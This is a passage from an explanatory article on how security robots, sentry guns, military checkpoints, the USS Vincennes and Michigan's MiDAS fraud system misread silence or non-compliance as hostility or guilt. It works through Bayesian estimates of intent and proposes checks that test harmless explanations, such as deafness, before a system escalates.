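| 1% | 0.4% | 14.5% | 67% | 98% |
| 1% | 4% | 9.5% | 17.5% | 92% |
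| 1% | 20% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 37% |
| 10% | 4% | 53% | 68% | 99% |
| 50% | 4% | 88% | 91% | 99.8% |

Hardly any of the people who fail to comply three times are able and willing to do so. The likely explanation then depends on whether the place has more hostile people or more people who cannot receive the order. With these failure rates, three failures make hostility more likely than not only if hostile people outnumber those who cannot receive the order by about 18% or more. That could be true in a front-line trench, but it is very unlikely in a care home, where even if one resident in a hundred wanted to hurt people, far more would be hard of hearing.

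Even a 1% base rate of hostile intent is probably far too high for most places where security robots work. In a garage with 1,000 visitors a day, it would mean that ten people a day intended to hurt somebody. If the rate were one in 100,000, the garage would still get an attacker every 100 days or so, and a person who had ignored three orders would have about a 1 in 4,700 chance of being one. Thieves are more common than attackers, so a system that counts them as hostile will start with too high a base rate.

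A designer can justify a higher base rate when there is separate, reliable evidence of danger, such as a credible report of gunfire. The report that identified Eyad al-Hallaq as a terrorist was not reliable. If a robot receives an alert, its base rate should be the share of such alerts that have turned out to be real.

Behaviour can also change the probability of hostility much faster than silence does. Suppose hostile people are 100 times as likely as harmless ones to run at someone while holding up a blade. In the original example, seeing this after one ignored order would raise the probability of hostility from 9.5% to about 91%. Officers in California saw roughly this kind of evidence when Gerritt Vos ran at them with a metal object over his head.

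### The checkpoints in Afghanistan

American and NATO troops in Afghanistan had to judge the intent of drivers who approached a checkpoint or convoy and did not stop. Oppel (2010) reported in *Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints* that troops killed 30 people and wounded 80 in convoy and checkpoint shootings between the summer of 2009 and March 2010. Military officials said none of the victims proved to be a danger.

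The figures became public after the commander, General Stanley McChrystal, answered questions from his troops. Talking Points Memo's *Gen. McChrystal* includes a fuller transcript. McChrystal said that in more than nine months he knew of no case in which troops had hurt someone and then found a suicide bomb or weapons in the vehicle. He said many of the vehicles had families in them. He added that drivers might not have known how they were supposed to respond and might have panicked at a warning shot.

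*Shootings of Afghans on Rise at Checkpoints* (Oppel, 2010) reports that troops killed at least 28 people and wounded 43 between January and early May 2010, up from 8 and 29 in the same period of 2009. Commanders still knew of no victim since the previous summer who had carried a weapon that endangered the troops.

If the invented example had matched Afghan checkpoints, about 17 of the 95 shootings in the March count would have hit an attacker. Even if only 3% of such shootings hit attackers, the count would have had about a 94% chance of including at least one attacker, assuming that the shootings were independent and the record was complete. So the drivers whom troops shot were probably very unlikely to be attackers, even though suicide car bombs were a real danger in the country.

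The record is less complete than that calculation assumes. It covers only people who were hurt, so it omits attackers who turned back at the first warning. It also omits anyone who obeyed every instruction and then set off a bomb. If a car exploded when troops fired at it, they may have recorded it as a suicide attack rather than a checkpoint shooting. That would remove the cases in which shooting was right, though whether this happened is unclear from the published accounts. There is no count of drivers who ignored a warning and passed unharmed, so nobody can calculate how often noncompliance led to a shooting.

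Deterrence is a harder problem because it makes the base rate depend on the rule. A bomber who knows that soldiers fire on cars that don't stop may choose another target. If the soldiers announced that they would never fire, more bombers might try the checkpoint, and ignoring an order would become stronger evidence of an attack. The 95 shootings therefore show that ignoring the warnings was a very poor sign of an attack under the rule then in force, but not that troops could safely have stopped shooting altogether. A concrete barrier that forces every car to slow down would also deter bombers, without requiring anyone to guess the driver's intent.

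Commanders worried that caution would endanger troops. Lieutenant General David Rodriguez told the New York Times that troops must not die because they thought they had no right to defend themselves. The Washington Times (2013) reported that American deaths rose faster than troop numbers in 2009 and 2010, under stricter rules, and that some analysts blamed the rules. It also called the connection "difficult to confirm", since troops were carrying out more raids and the Taliban were planting more bombs. Even if the analysts were right, the deaths would be weak evidence about checkpoints, because the rules also limited air and artillery strikes.

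A NATO spokesman told Oppel that soldiers who open fire in these situations are "more likely to be hurting someone who is confused rather than dangerous", which fits the arithmetic fairly well.

### How soldiers judged intent

*Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, draws on interviews with about 50 people, mostly serving soldiers and veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan. They described why so many harmless drivers kept going: some had faulty brakes, were on the phone or drunk, couldn't hear warning shots over the radio, or couldn't read the signs without their glasses. One was rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. An officer estimated that "nine times out of ten" people who came too close simply weren't paying attention.

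Several of these causes would prevent a driver from obeying any of the warnings. A driver with no brakes will fail to stop for a sign, a laser and a warning shot, and will look more determined each time. Yet an Army lawyer told the clinic that soldiers take a car that keeps speeding to mean that "they've seen my shot, they know my rules, they are purposefully violating them". In this merged model, soldiers assume that the driver received the warning, then treat his failure to stop as evidence of what he wants.

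The interviews can't show how common each cause was, and people may remember the pregnant woman better than the tenth driver with a phone. But these explanations are all ordinary, and a soldier could have listed most of them before the war.

The political scientist Thomas Gregory studied 154 declassified reports of checkpoint incidents in Iraq. According to Inkstick's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints More Dangerous*, the behaviour that preceded shootings included driving too fast, drifting into the wrong lane, avoiding eye contact, walking erratically and becoming agitated when soldiers stopped someone. Soldiers often wrote about bad feelings and gut instincts, even when investigators had asked them only for facts. Being a man of military age was enough to make them uneasy. Investigators still found that the soldiers had followed the rules in more than three-quarters of the incidents.

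Some of this suspicion was reasonable. An earlier attack at the same checkpoint is a good reason to assume a higher base rate of attacks. Most attackers probably were young men, but so were many of the other drivers. If 95% of attackers and 50% of all drivers were men of military age, knowing that a driver was one would less than double the odds of an attack. Agitation is even weaker evidence when several rifles are pointed at the driver.

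The pieces of evidence also overlap. A soldier who is already uneasy about young men may notice one young man's nervousness and miss the same nervousness in an older woman. He then counts the man's age and nervousness as separate warnings, though the first led him to notice the second. Gregory argues that tighter rules won't fix this, because the feelings come before the rules.

### How many people cannot follow a spoken order

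The 4% in the example is invented, and no survey measures how many people would fail to follow a robot's order. Health and census figures give a rough idea of the scale.

The World Health Organization estimates that nearly 20% of the world's people have some hearing loss and that over 5%, or 430 million, have disabling hearing loss, defined as a loss of more than 35 decibels in the better ear. Among people over 60, over 25% have disabling hearing loss. Alltucker (2026) reports in USA Today that 7.4 million Americans have Alzheimer's disease at age 65 or over, about one in nine people in that age group. Other forms of dementia add to that number.

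In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that about 1 in 31 eight-year-olds at its monitoring sites had been identified as autistic. It estimates a lower rate for adults, roughly 2%. According to Census Bureau surveys, about 8% of people in the United States aged five and over speak English less than "very well".

These figures shouldn't be added up, because they overlap (many people with dementia are also hard of hearing) and most of the people included would obey a clear order most of the time. Somebody with moderate hearing loss may hear a loudspeaker well at five metres, and a person who speaks English less than very well usually knows "stop". But the figures leave out everyone who is wearing headphones, asleep, drunk or standing next to a busy road. A total of 4% seems plausible for an ordinary street, but it would be much too low for a hospital, an airport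 full of foreign visitors or a park where people sleep.

The rate at which able people fail to comply isn't fixed at 5% either. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews experiments on whether people do what robots ask and finds conflicting results. In one study, people complied more with a robot guard when it seemed more human-like, but in several others a human-like design made no significant difference. People may also reject a robot's authority to punish them. If able and willing people ignored 30% of orders because they did not take the robot seriously, a single failure would put the probability of hostility at 2.7% instead of 9.5%.

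A company could partly measure how noncompliance relates to intent before it armed a robot or connected it to the police. It could log how many people stay after one, two and three orders to leave, then send an employee to find out why. Hangzhou's traffic robots have already issued more than enough warnings for a first estimate.

### What the police figures can't answer

Disability campaigners often say that a third to a half of the people killed by American police are disabled. This figure is a rough estimate, and it doesn't measure the probability that someone who ignores an order is disabled.

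It comes from Perry and Carter-Long (2016), in *The Ruderman White Paper*, which the Ruderman Family Foundation commissioned to study how the media cover police violence. As the authors say openly, nobody knows the true figure, because police forces did not have to record it. They looked at several partial counts instead:

- The Guardian's database classed 27% of people killed by police in 2015 as having mental health issues.
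- The Washington Post found signs of mental illness in 235 of 944 people shot dead by police that year, or 25%.
- The Portland Press Herald linked 42% of police killings between 2000 and 2011 to mental illness.
- A study of 358 police shootings in San Diego found that 81% of the people were mentally ill, impaired by drugs or both.

From this range, Perry and Carter-Long judged it "safe to say" that the answer was a third to a half. They didn't calculate this figure, but reasoned correctly that counts of mental illness miss other disabilities. They also used a broad definition of disability that covers physical, intellectual and psychiatric conditions. This definition includes Eric Garner, who had asthma and diabetes, and Freddie Gray, who had lead poisoning. Garner's asthma matters a great deal to how he died in a chokehold, but it would not have stopped him from hearing an order. The paper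 also applies the same range to both killings and all police use of force, although its sources mostly counted killings and shootings.

The paper notes that about one in five American adults has a disability, so if the estimate is right, police kill disabled people at two to four times the rate of others. This is a serious matter for the police, but a robot needs to know what share of the people who ignore its orders are hostile and what share cannot comply. The estimate doesn't provide those shares because it covers only people killed by police, and most people who ignore an order are not killed.

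The estimate also fits very different explanations. Officers may often mistake inability for defiance, as they did with several of the people described above. People in crisis may often threaten officers with weapons. Perry and Carter-Long themselves describe the most common killing as one in which police shoot a person in a mental health crisis who has gotten hold of a weapon. Disabled people may also meet the police more often. *Structural ableism in public health and healthcare* cites a finding that 42.7% of disabled Americans have been arrested by age 28, compared with 29.7% of others.

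Even when police use force on people in crisis, few of the encounters end in death. MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* describes an investigation that matched emergency calls about mental health with police records in 16 cities. Police used non-fatal force on 78 people in crisis for every one they killed. Those records still omit encounters that ended without force, which would be most of a robot's encounters.

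### Inferring goals from actions

Instead of counting failures, a more ambitious system could ask what goal would explain everything the person is doing. This is called *inverse planning*. Planning starts with a goal and produces actions, and inverse planning starts with the actions and works back to the goal. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) gives the basic rule, which is Bayes' rule again:

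P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To estimate the first term on the right, the system works out what it would do if it had each goal. The better an action serves a goal, the more probable the action is under that goal. If a man walks straight to a car, tries the key and opens the bonnet, his actions fit "get my car started" much better than "attack someone".

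People routinely infer what someone wants from what they do, and they take into account what that person knows. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested this with animations of a hungry student looking for a food truck. In one, the student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck. He walks past it and round a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, then turns back and eats at the Korean truck. Viewers concluded that he had wanted the Mexican truck, which wasn't there that day, and had wrongly believed it was behind the building.

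Baker and colleagues built a model that jointly infers what the student wants, sees and believes. Across 73 scenarios, its estimates had a correlation with viewers' judgements of 0.91 for what he wanted and 0.78 for what he believed. A simpler version assumes the student already knows where every truck is. Its correlation was 0.72 for wants and −0.02 for beliefs, which is no better than guessing. The simpler version cannot represent a mistaken belief, so when a student acts on one, it attributes the action to what he wants instead.

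A security system makes the same error if it assumes that everyone knows about the order. It then treats a man who stays where he is because he heard nothing as one who heard the order and prefers to stay. In the worked example, this assumption moves the 4% who cannot receive the order into the able and willing group. The estimated probability of hostility is then 15% after one failure and 98% after three, even worse than the merged model's 92%.

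Researchers build models that assume the person being watched has perfect knowledge of the surroundings, usually because this makes the calculation easier. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) does so in a small puzzle world, where the assumption does no harm. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, published later that year, drops the assumption and infers goals and beliefs together. Similarly, a robot has to estimate the probability that a man heard its order, and consider what he would do if he had heard it and if he hadn't. A general-purpose AI model needs the same care, because it may well assume that the man heard if it is told only that the robot ordered him to leave and he is still there.

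Most inverse-planning models allow for mistakes by assuming that people usually choose the best action for their goal but sometimes pick a worse one at random. Like coin tosses, random mistakes are a poor description of deafness, because deafness lasts from one instruction to the next. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows how treating a lasting cause as noise can lead to the wrong conclusion. In one example, a person chooses a doughnut shop on two days out of three, and a standard model infers that they prefer doughnuts. The paper's model also allows for the possibility that someone plans to go to a vegetarian café but gives in to temptation on the way, and it puts the probability that the person prefers the café at 59%. Repeated silence in response to instructions can likewise have a single cause that has little to do with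 what the person wants.

Newer systems choose for themselves which mental states to consider. *AutoToM* (2025) proposes a model of the person's mind and then adjusts it, so it could in principle add "may not have heard" when a simpler explanation fits badly. But hostility explains silence quite well, so a system that looks for another explanation only when the first one fails may never consider deafness. The designer should therefore include that possibility from the start.

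All of these models also assume that people act more or less rationally on what they believe. Baker and colleagues left 5 of their 78 scenarios out of the analysis because the student's behaviour was not consistent with that of a rational agent. A robot on patrol can't exclude people this way. Someone who is panicking, or delirious like Donald Burgess, may have no plan to infer. Unless the system includes "confused" and "frightened" among the possible explanations, it will assign their probability to other explanations.

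## How escalation rules turn silence into force

Several of the machines described so far follow a prewritten escalation ladder and move up it when time runs out, without ever estimating whether the person is hostile. The ladder is a short program with *states* (what the machine is doing at the moment), *triggers* (events that move it to another state), timeouts, and a *default* (what it does when no answer comes). People who cannot answer always get the default, so it largely determines how the machine treats them.

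### A ladder written out

Suppose an armed robot guards a yard and checks only whether a person is still inside. If the person leaves, the robot goes back to watching.

| State | What the robot does | Timeout | Person who refuses | Person who did not hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Order | Plays "Leave the area" | 20 seconds | Stays, so robot moves to 2 | Stays, so robot moves to 2 |
| 2. Warning | Repeats the order louder and threatens force | 20 seconds | Stays, so robot moves to 3 | Stays, so robot moves to 3 |
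| 3. Approach | Drives up and repeats the threat | 10 seconds | Stays, so robot moves to 4 | Sees the robot but not what it wants, so robot moves to 4 |
| 4. Force | Fires an electric shock device | None | Gets the shock | Gets the shock |

A person who cannot comply and a person who refuses trigger the same transition at all three timeouts. The robot's next state depends only on its current state and its sensor readings, which show in both cases that the person is still there. More warnings do not help distinguish the two, as the example with 10,000 people showed. To tell them apart, the robot needs another input, such as a reply or a gesture.

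That input may well be available. When the robot drives up, a deaf man may look startled, point to his ear or hold out his phone, while a man who has been refusing all along probably won't. The camera records these reactions, but the program has no rule for responding to them.

The ladder also fails people who are obeying. A woman in a wheelchair who heads for the gate at once may need 90 seconds to cross the yard, and the robot will shock her after 50. A man who sits down and shows his empty hands is less dangerous, but the timer keeps running because he is still in the yard.

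### Sentry guns, soldiers and police

According to Military Periscope, South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun (also called the SGR-1) treats anyone it detects as an enemy by default and tries to identify them by voice recognition and an access code. This challenge works well for a South Korean patrol that knows the code. A defector from the North may understand the challenge and want to cooperate but have no code to give. A wounded South Korean soldier may know the code but be unable to say it clearly. Both would fail the challenge, as an infiltrator would.

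The gun can alert a command center, and it has several ways to use force. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin's latest* describes machine guns with real or rubber bullets and an acoustic device whose tone is strong enough to make intruders nauseous and drop them to the ground. The version the army tested at a guard post in July 2010 also had a 40-mm grenade launcher, according to Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010). The acoustic device is an odd step before gunfire, because a man retching on the ground is less able to give a password or walk away.

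Accounts differ on whether the gun can fire without a person's approval. An essay in Lawfare cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, several news organisations and a report for the US Office of Naval Research as saying that it has an autonomous function. The manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, denied this. It said in 2007 that a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically. Stanford CIS's *The South Korean Sentry*, which carries an extract from the Lawfare essay, concludes that nobody can be sure and adds that neither the company nor South Korea could admit to an autonomous function if there were one.

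The company's motive is a fair reason to distrust its denial, but it isn't evidence that the function exists. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons and has no reason to protect Samsung, describes the gun as firing "if a human grants the command". Both accounts could be true, since the software could include an automatic mode that the army never switched on. A person therefore probably had to authorise fire from the guns that South Korea tested, but it is unknown whether those guns had an unused automatic mode.

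A human operator helps only if he has information that the gun lacks. An alert that reads "intruder, no valid code" already suggests what to do. Video is better, because the operator can see whether the intruder has his hands up. The photograph captioned by Human Rights Watch shows a test with a surrendering soldier, so someone had at least considered the problem.

American soldiers learned an escalation ladder often shortened to "shout, show, shove, shoot": shout a warning, show a weapon, use physical restraint, and finally fire, starting with warning shots where the rules allow them. At checkpoints, signs, lasers and flares replace some of the early steps. This ladder is better than the yard robot's in one respect. It uses different kinds of signal, so a driver who misses the shout may see the laser.

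At a checkpoint, soldiers can move through the escalation ladder faster than a driver can respond. If a car approaches at 60 km/h and soldiers use the ladder between 200 and 50 metres away, the car covers that distance in nine seconds, which leaves less than two seconds for each of five steps. A driver typically needs over a second to react and two or three more to brake, so soldiers could go from the first warning to lethal fire while he was still slowing down for the second warning. Starting further out gives him more time but makes the signs harder to read.

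Many American police officers learn a shorter ladder, "ask, tell, make". The officer asks a person to do something, then orders it, then uses force. This starts politely and keeps officers from arguing indefinitely with somebody who has plainly refused. But asking and telling both rely on speech, so a deaf man who can't hear the request won't hear the order either. The slogan also doesn't specify how long to wait, so that depends on the officer's patience. Kristian White waited less than three minutes before using force on a 95-year-old woman. An officer can abandon the ladder when something seems wrong, but a machine can do so only if somebody programmed it to.

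With the talking cameras from Verkada and LVT, a guard or police officer carries out the last step, so the wording of the request matters a great deal. "A man has ignored three warnings" and "a man has not reacted to three recorded messages and may not have heard them" can describe the same video, but an officer who receives the first will arrive expecting defiance.

### Michigan's unanswered questionnaires

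Escalation rules can do serious harm without a weapon. In October 2013, Michigan started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to handle unemployment benefits. Until August 2015, it could decide on its own that a person had committed fraud.

The process began when information conflicted, for instance when a claimant and an employer gave different answers. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023), MiDAS could then stop payments and create a case that established overpayments and fraud penalties. It also sent a questionnaire to resolve the conflict. The ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) confirms that failing to return the questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud. Steve Gray, a lawyer who worked with claimants, told Michigan Public (2015) that the system waited 10 days for a response.

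The claimant then had 30 days to contest the finding. After that it became final, and the state could take wages or tax refunds worth up to four times the amount at issue, as Michigan Public (2016) reported. MiDAS therefore counted silence against a person twice, though both silences could easily have the same cause. Someone who has moved could miss both the questionnaire and the notice. The state's auditor found that many of the accused had never been notified. The four people in the *Cahoo* case had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency flagged them, and a person who went back to work months ago has little reason to watch for letters from the unemployment office.

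The best-known error rate for the system is 93%, from a review, made public in December 2016, of findings made by computer (Associated Press, 2017). A fuller review the following summer, described in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), gave a lower rate and covered 62,784 cases in which people received a fraud penalty and did not appeal.

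| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together that comes to about 44,000 reversals, which means the agency later withdrew 70% of the accusations that people in this group had left unanswered. Since none of them had appealed, the figure is a rare measurement of how reliably silence indicates guilt.

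The review's 85% figure doesn't isolate the first silence, because it combines unreturned questionnaires with answers that the software judged wrong. Bad data also contributed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a fault in importing records that often led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed. The investigators were wrong less often than the computer, though the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases, and 44% is still a terrible error rate for fraud accusations.

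In most of the reversed cases, MiDAS had correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly classified it as intentional fraud. A benefits office needs some default because it can't wait forever for a form. But it could have used payment records to recover the overpayment without adding a penalty, since a missing form cannot show that someone lied.

Claimants had mixed results in court. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let a due process lawsuit proceed, holding that any reasonable official would have known it was unlawful to take people's property in the way the plaintiffs alleged. By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained, and evidence showed that each had been sent notices and had a chance to appeal before losing any money. The same court ruled that two agency supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly forbidden this procedure. It did not decide whether the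 questionnaires were constitutional, though the trial judge had thought they were not because they didn't specify what the person had supposedly done wrong. In a separate case, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state, which then settled for $20 million.

### Nine warnings to an airliner

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and was climbing normally towards Dubai. Two missiles hit it about seven minutes after take-off.

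An operator on the Vincennes labelled the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy" before anyone had tried to contact it. The ship and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, then sent nine radio warnings, which the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) lists in order.

| Time (GMT) | Frequency | How the warning addressed the aircraft | What it asked for |
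|---|---|---|---|
| 06:49 | 243 MHz | "Unidentified Iranian aircraft" | State intentions |
| 06:50 | 121.5 MHz | "Unknown aircraft" | Remain clear |
| 06:51 | 243 MHz | "Iranian fighter" | Turn to course 270 |
| 06:51 | 121.5 MHz | "Unidentified aircraft" | Turn to course 270 |
| 06:52 | 243 MHz | "Iran aircraft fighter" | Turn to course 270 |
| 06:52 | 121.5 MHz | "Unknown aircraft" | Nothing specific |
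| 06:52 | 243 MHz | "Iranian F-14" | Turn to course 270 |
| 06:53 | 121.5 MHz (from the Sides) | By its transponder code | Not recorded |
| 06:54 | 243 MHz | Not recorded | Not recorded |

According to UPI (1988), the UN's civil aviation agency found that the airliner lacked the equipment to receive any of the warnings on 243 MHz, a military distress frequency. The agency counted seven challenges on that frequency rather than five, but the pilot could not have heard any of them. An airliner without the right radio will never answer on 243 MHz, so silence there can't make an attacker more likely than an airliner, however often the ship calls.

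The other four warnings were on 121.5 MHz, the civilian distress frequency, which Iran Air had told its crews to monitor over the Gulf. The UN agency thought the crew either weren't listening in the first minutes of the flight or didn't realise that the calls were for them. The Navy's investigators judged that the pilot probably wasn't listening, since he was busy climbing and talking to two sets of air traffic controllers. According to an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute, only the warning from the Sides, about 40 seconds before the Vincennes fired, was so clear that the pilot could not have thought it was for another aircraft.

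Even a pilot who heard everything on 121.5 MHz would have received different instructions from one minute to the next. Obeying could also be dangerous. On June 8, a British Airways pilot had turned when a different American warship ordered it, and nearly collided with another airliner.

The Americans also tried to signal the aircraft with radar. Both ships had orders to point their missile-guidance radar at it, which a fighter pilot's instruments would detect. David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, said that when his side did this to Iranian military aircraft, "they went home". This aircraft kept coming, which was evidence that it was an airliner, because airliners don't normally carry equipment to detect such radar. A determined attacker might have kept coming too, but Carlson judged the aircraft no threat because it was climbing, slow and giving off no radar signals, and no F-14 had ever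 attacked a ship in this way.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded the important facts correctly, though people often cite the case as a failure of automation. Its tapes show the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. But the crew told their captain, Will Rogers, that it was an F-14 and, near the end, that it was descending. The F-14 report probably came from an operator who had left a manual setting pointed at the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

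The design still made the mistake easier to make. The operator had to move that setting by hand as the aircraft moved, and the large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and nobody had claimed that it could. It supplied speed, range and a firing solution much faster than people could find out who was on board.

Besides triggering the next step, the unanswered warnings seem to have distorted how the crew read other evidence. One sailor kept reporting a descent while his own screen would have shown a climb. General George Crist, the officer in charge of US forces in the region, endorsed the explanation that the sailor was certain he was watching an F-14 that would not acknowledge repeated warnings, and that his mind rejected whatever didn't fit.

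Rogers had a serious defence. The aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute, and he still held his fire when it passed the 20-mile mark he had set. An Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats "until proved otherwise", and that "The proof never came." Crowe also said that the airliner's failure to monitor the frequency and respond was significantly negligent.

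The crew may well have neglected a duty to listen, but missing a radio call is not an attack. Crowe's standard also required proof from people who did not know anyone was asking for it. The investigators found that no one can know whether an aircraft has heard a challenge "unless it replies or turns away". They recommended that future warnings give the aircraft's transponder code first, so that a pilot would recognise his own. Crist rejected their wording because he thought a revision already in use was good enough.

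### A robot that takes silence for an emergency

One prototype uses almost the same algorithm as the yard robot but interprets silence in the opposite way. *From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that keeps an older person company at home. If it detects signs of trouble, it stops moving, raises its body, switches a light to yellow and asks "Are you okay?" The person can say "okay" or press a button to end the check. If the person doesn't respond in time, the robot sounds an alarm, and the system can email or text the person's contacts.

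The software looks for four signs: a sudden drop of the body, lying down for five seconds, closed eyes for five seconds and phrases such as "I fell". Each sign counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not, and together they give a risk score:

R = min(1, 0.55 × fall + 0.35 × lying + 0.25 × eyes closed + 0.50 × distress phrase)

The robot gives the person 60 seconds to answer if the score is at least 0.5, 40 seconds at 0.7 and 20 seconds at 0.9. Lying down or closing the eyes is also enough to start a 60-second check. If a woman falls, for example, the score is 0.55 and she has 60 seconds to answer. If she stays on the floor, the score rises to 0.90 and the robot gives her 20 seconds from that point. In five staged trials of this sequence, the robot raised the alarm after an average of 27 seconds.

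Lying down with closed eyes adds up to 0.60, so the full minute still applies. Meng and colleagues chose these weights because a nap would explain both signs. They considered what harmless cause could produce the evidence before letting it speed up the response. Neither MiDAS nor the yard robot accounts for harmless causes this way.

The deadline can get shorter but never longer, even if the signs disappear. This rule makes sense for a fall, because someone who has crawled out of view may still need help. The same rule would be dangerous in a security robot, because a man who put down a knife would still face the deadline set while he was holding it.

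The evidence for the prototype is thin so far. The prototype followed the rules in all 105 automated trials and in 25 physical ones, but a single researcher acted out every fall. The tests show that the timers work but don't measure how often the robot would raise a false alarm in a real home. Meng and colleagues point out that someone who is asleep may not answer, and the alarm then goes off after a minute. A deaf person who is asleep would miss both the question and the yellow light.

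| System | How long it waits | What silence leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Knightscope robot in Denver | 5 seconds | Human guards |
| Companion robot | 20 to 60 seconds | An alarm and messages to contacts |
| Verkada camera, on one recommended setting | About a minute | A siren, a guard or the police |
| USS Vincennes | About 5 minutes from first warning to launch | Missiles |
| MiDAS | 10 days | A finding of fraud |

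The harm a mistake causes depends little on how long the system waits and more on what happens when nobody responds. The shortest wait leads only to a visit from guards, while a ten-day wait didn't help people who never received the questionnaire. If the companion robot raises an alert because a man is napping, his daughter gets a text message. But if she can't reach him and calls the police, an officer may arrive knowing only that a man isn't answering, so the message should mention that he may be asleep or hard of hearing.

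Rogers had no response that suited both an airliner and an attacker. No American fighter was close enough to go and look. On the ground, a response that suits both possibilities is usually available. If the patrol robot in the car park treated the woman's silence as a sign that she might need help, it would send a guard to ask. The guard would find out about the dead battery, or about a break-in if that were what was happening.

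## Finding out why a person has not complied

A robot that gets no response can test the harmless explanations before it escalates, and most of these tests take little effort. For example, the robot in the car park could show its message on a screen, and the woman could answer by pointing at her open bonnet.

| Check | Explanation it tests | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the order was audible and possible | Traffic drowned it out, the gate is locked, or two machines gave conflicting orders | A microphone can show that the sound reached the person, but not that they heard it |
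| Use another channel | The person is deaf or wearing headphones | A blind person misses a screen, and a sleeping person misses both |
| Ask for one simple action | The order was too long, too vague or too hard to remember | Someone who is delirious may not manage even one action |
| Wait | The person needs time to understand or to move | Someone with dementia may forget the order, and an attacker gains time |
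| Ask for any sign of understanding | The person understood but can't obey, or has a reason to stay | Some people say yes to everything, and attackers can nod too |
| Listen to bystanders | Somebody nearby knows what is wrong | Often nobody is there, and an accomplice can lie |
| Look for partial compliance | The person is obeying slowly or misunderstood part of the order | An attacker can pretend to obey in order to get closer |

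A robot should first check whether the person could hear and obey its instruction, because repeating it won't help if they couldn't. It can use its microphone to compare the volume of its loudspeaker with the background noise, and its map to confirm that the exit is open. People also have to notice the robot. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study in which researchers walked beside delivery robots, reports that near-collisions were frequent on a busy street because the robots were only knee-high and very few pedestrians looked down.

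*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes a delivery robot that honked repeatedly at a person who was handing out leaflets and absorbed in a phone. When the robot met a barking dog, it quietly drove round it, as it could probably have done with the person.

To test whether a person has understood, the robot has to ask for a simple action that people rarely do by chance, such as raising one hand or touching the screen. "Stay where you are" is a poor test because a person who heard nothing will also stay where they are, though almost anybody can obey it, even without working arms. Some people can't do either of the other actions, so the robot should accept a nod, a flash of the headlights or a message on a phone instead.

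*Reassessing Police De-Escalation Training* (Engel and Cherkauskas, 2026) quotes a model policy from American police organisations, which advises giving people "a reasonable amount of time and opportunity to respond before force is used". The policy makes exceptions if waiting would endanger somebody or let a suspect escape, destroy evidence or commit a crime. A car-park robot that has told someone to leave shouldn't copy the exception for escape, because a person who leaves has complied.

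Once a person has answered, the system has to keep acting on the answer for more than a few seconds. The companion robot that asks "Are you okay?" does this well. When somebody who is lying down says "okay", the software ignores the fact that they are lying down until they get up, so the same nap can't immediately start another check. A security robot could treat the woman's explanation about her battery the same way. But an unpressed alarm button is weak evidence that someone is okay. Meng and colleagues cite research showing that many older people with alarm pendants don't press them in a real emergency because they don't want to be a burden.

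Bystanders may already know why a person hasn't complied. According to Route Fifty, a 12-year-old girl was among those who shouted at the officers in Oklahoma City, crying, "Don't kill him, he's deaf." A machine needs a rule that stops its timer when it hears a warning like that, but it can't count on hearing one. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes a robot that needed help in three public places for a total of 15.5 hours and received it from passers-by 29 times. The recorded foot traffic suggests that about 13,000 people walked past, so roughly one in 450 helped. People may be quicker to speak up for a neighbour at gunpoint than for a confused robot, but a crowd's silence is still weak evidence that the person is able to comply.

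It is sensible to let a bystander's word slow a robot down, but never to let that word alone speed it up. Route Fifty reports that a 2016 settlement with the police in Columbia, South Carolina, barred officers from using members of the public or children as interpreters. That makes sense for questioning a suspect, when a mistranslation could send somebody to prison, but it does not justify ignoring a girl who says that a man is deaf. An accomplice could lie to gain a minute or two, though this matters less if the robot keeps its distance and keeps watching.

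### What a sign adds

In the invented example, 417 people did not comply with three spoken orders, and 17.5% of them were hostile. Suppose the robot then lights up a sign with an arrow and a picture of a person walking out. Among people who cannot receive spoken orders, 20% do not follow the sign, compared with 90% of hostile people and 5% of everyone else.

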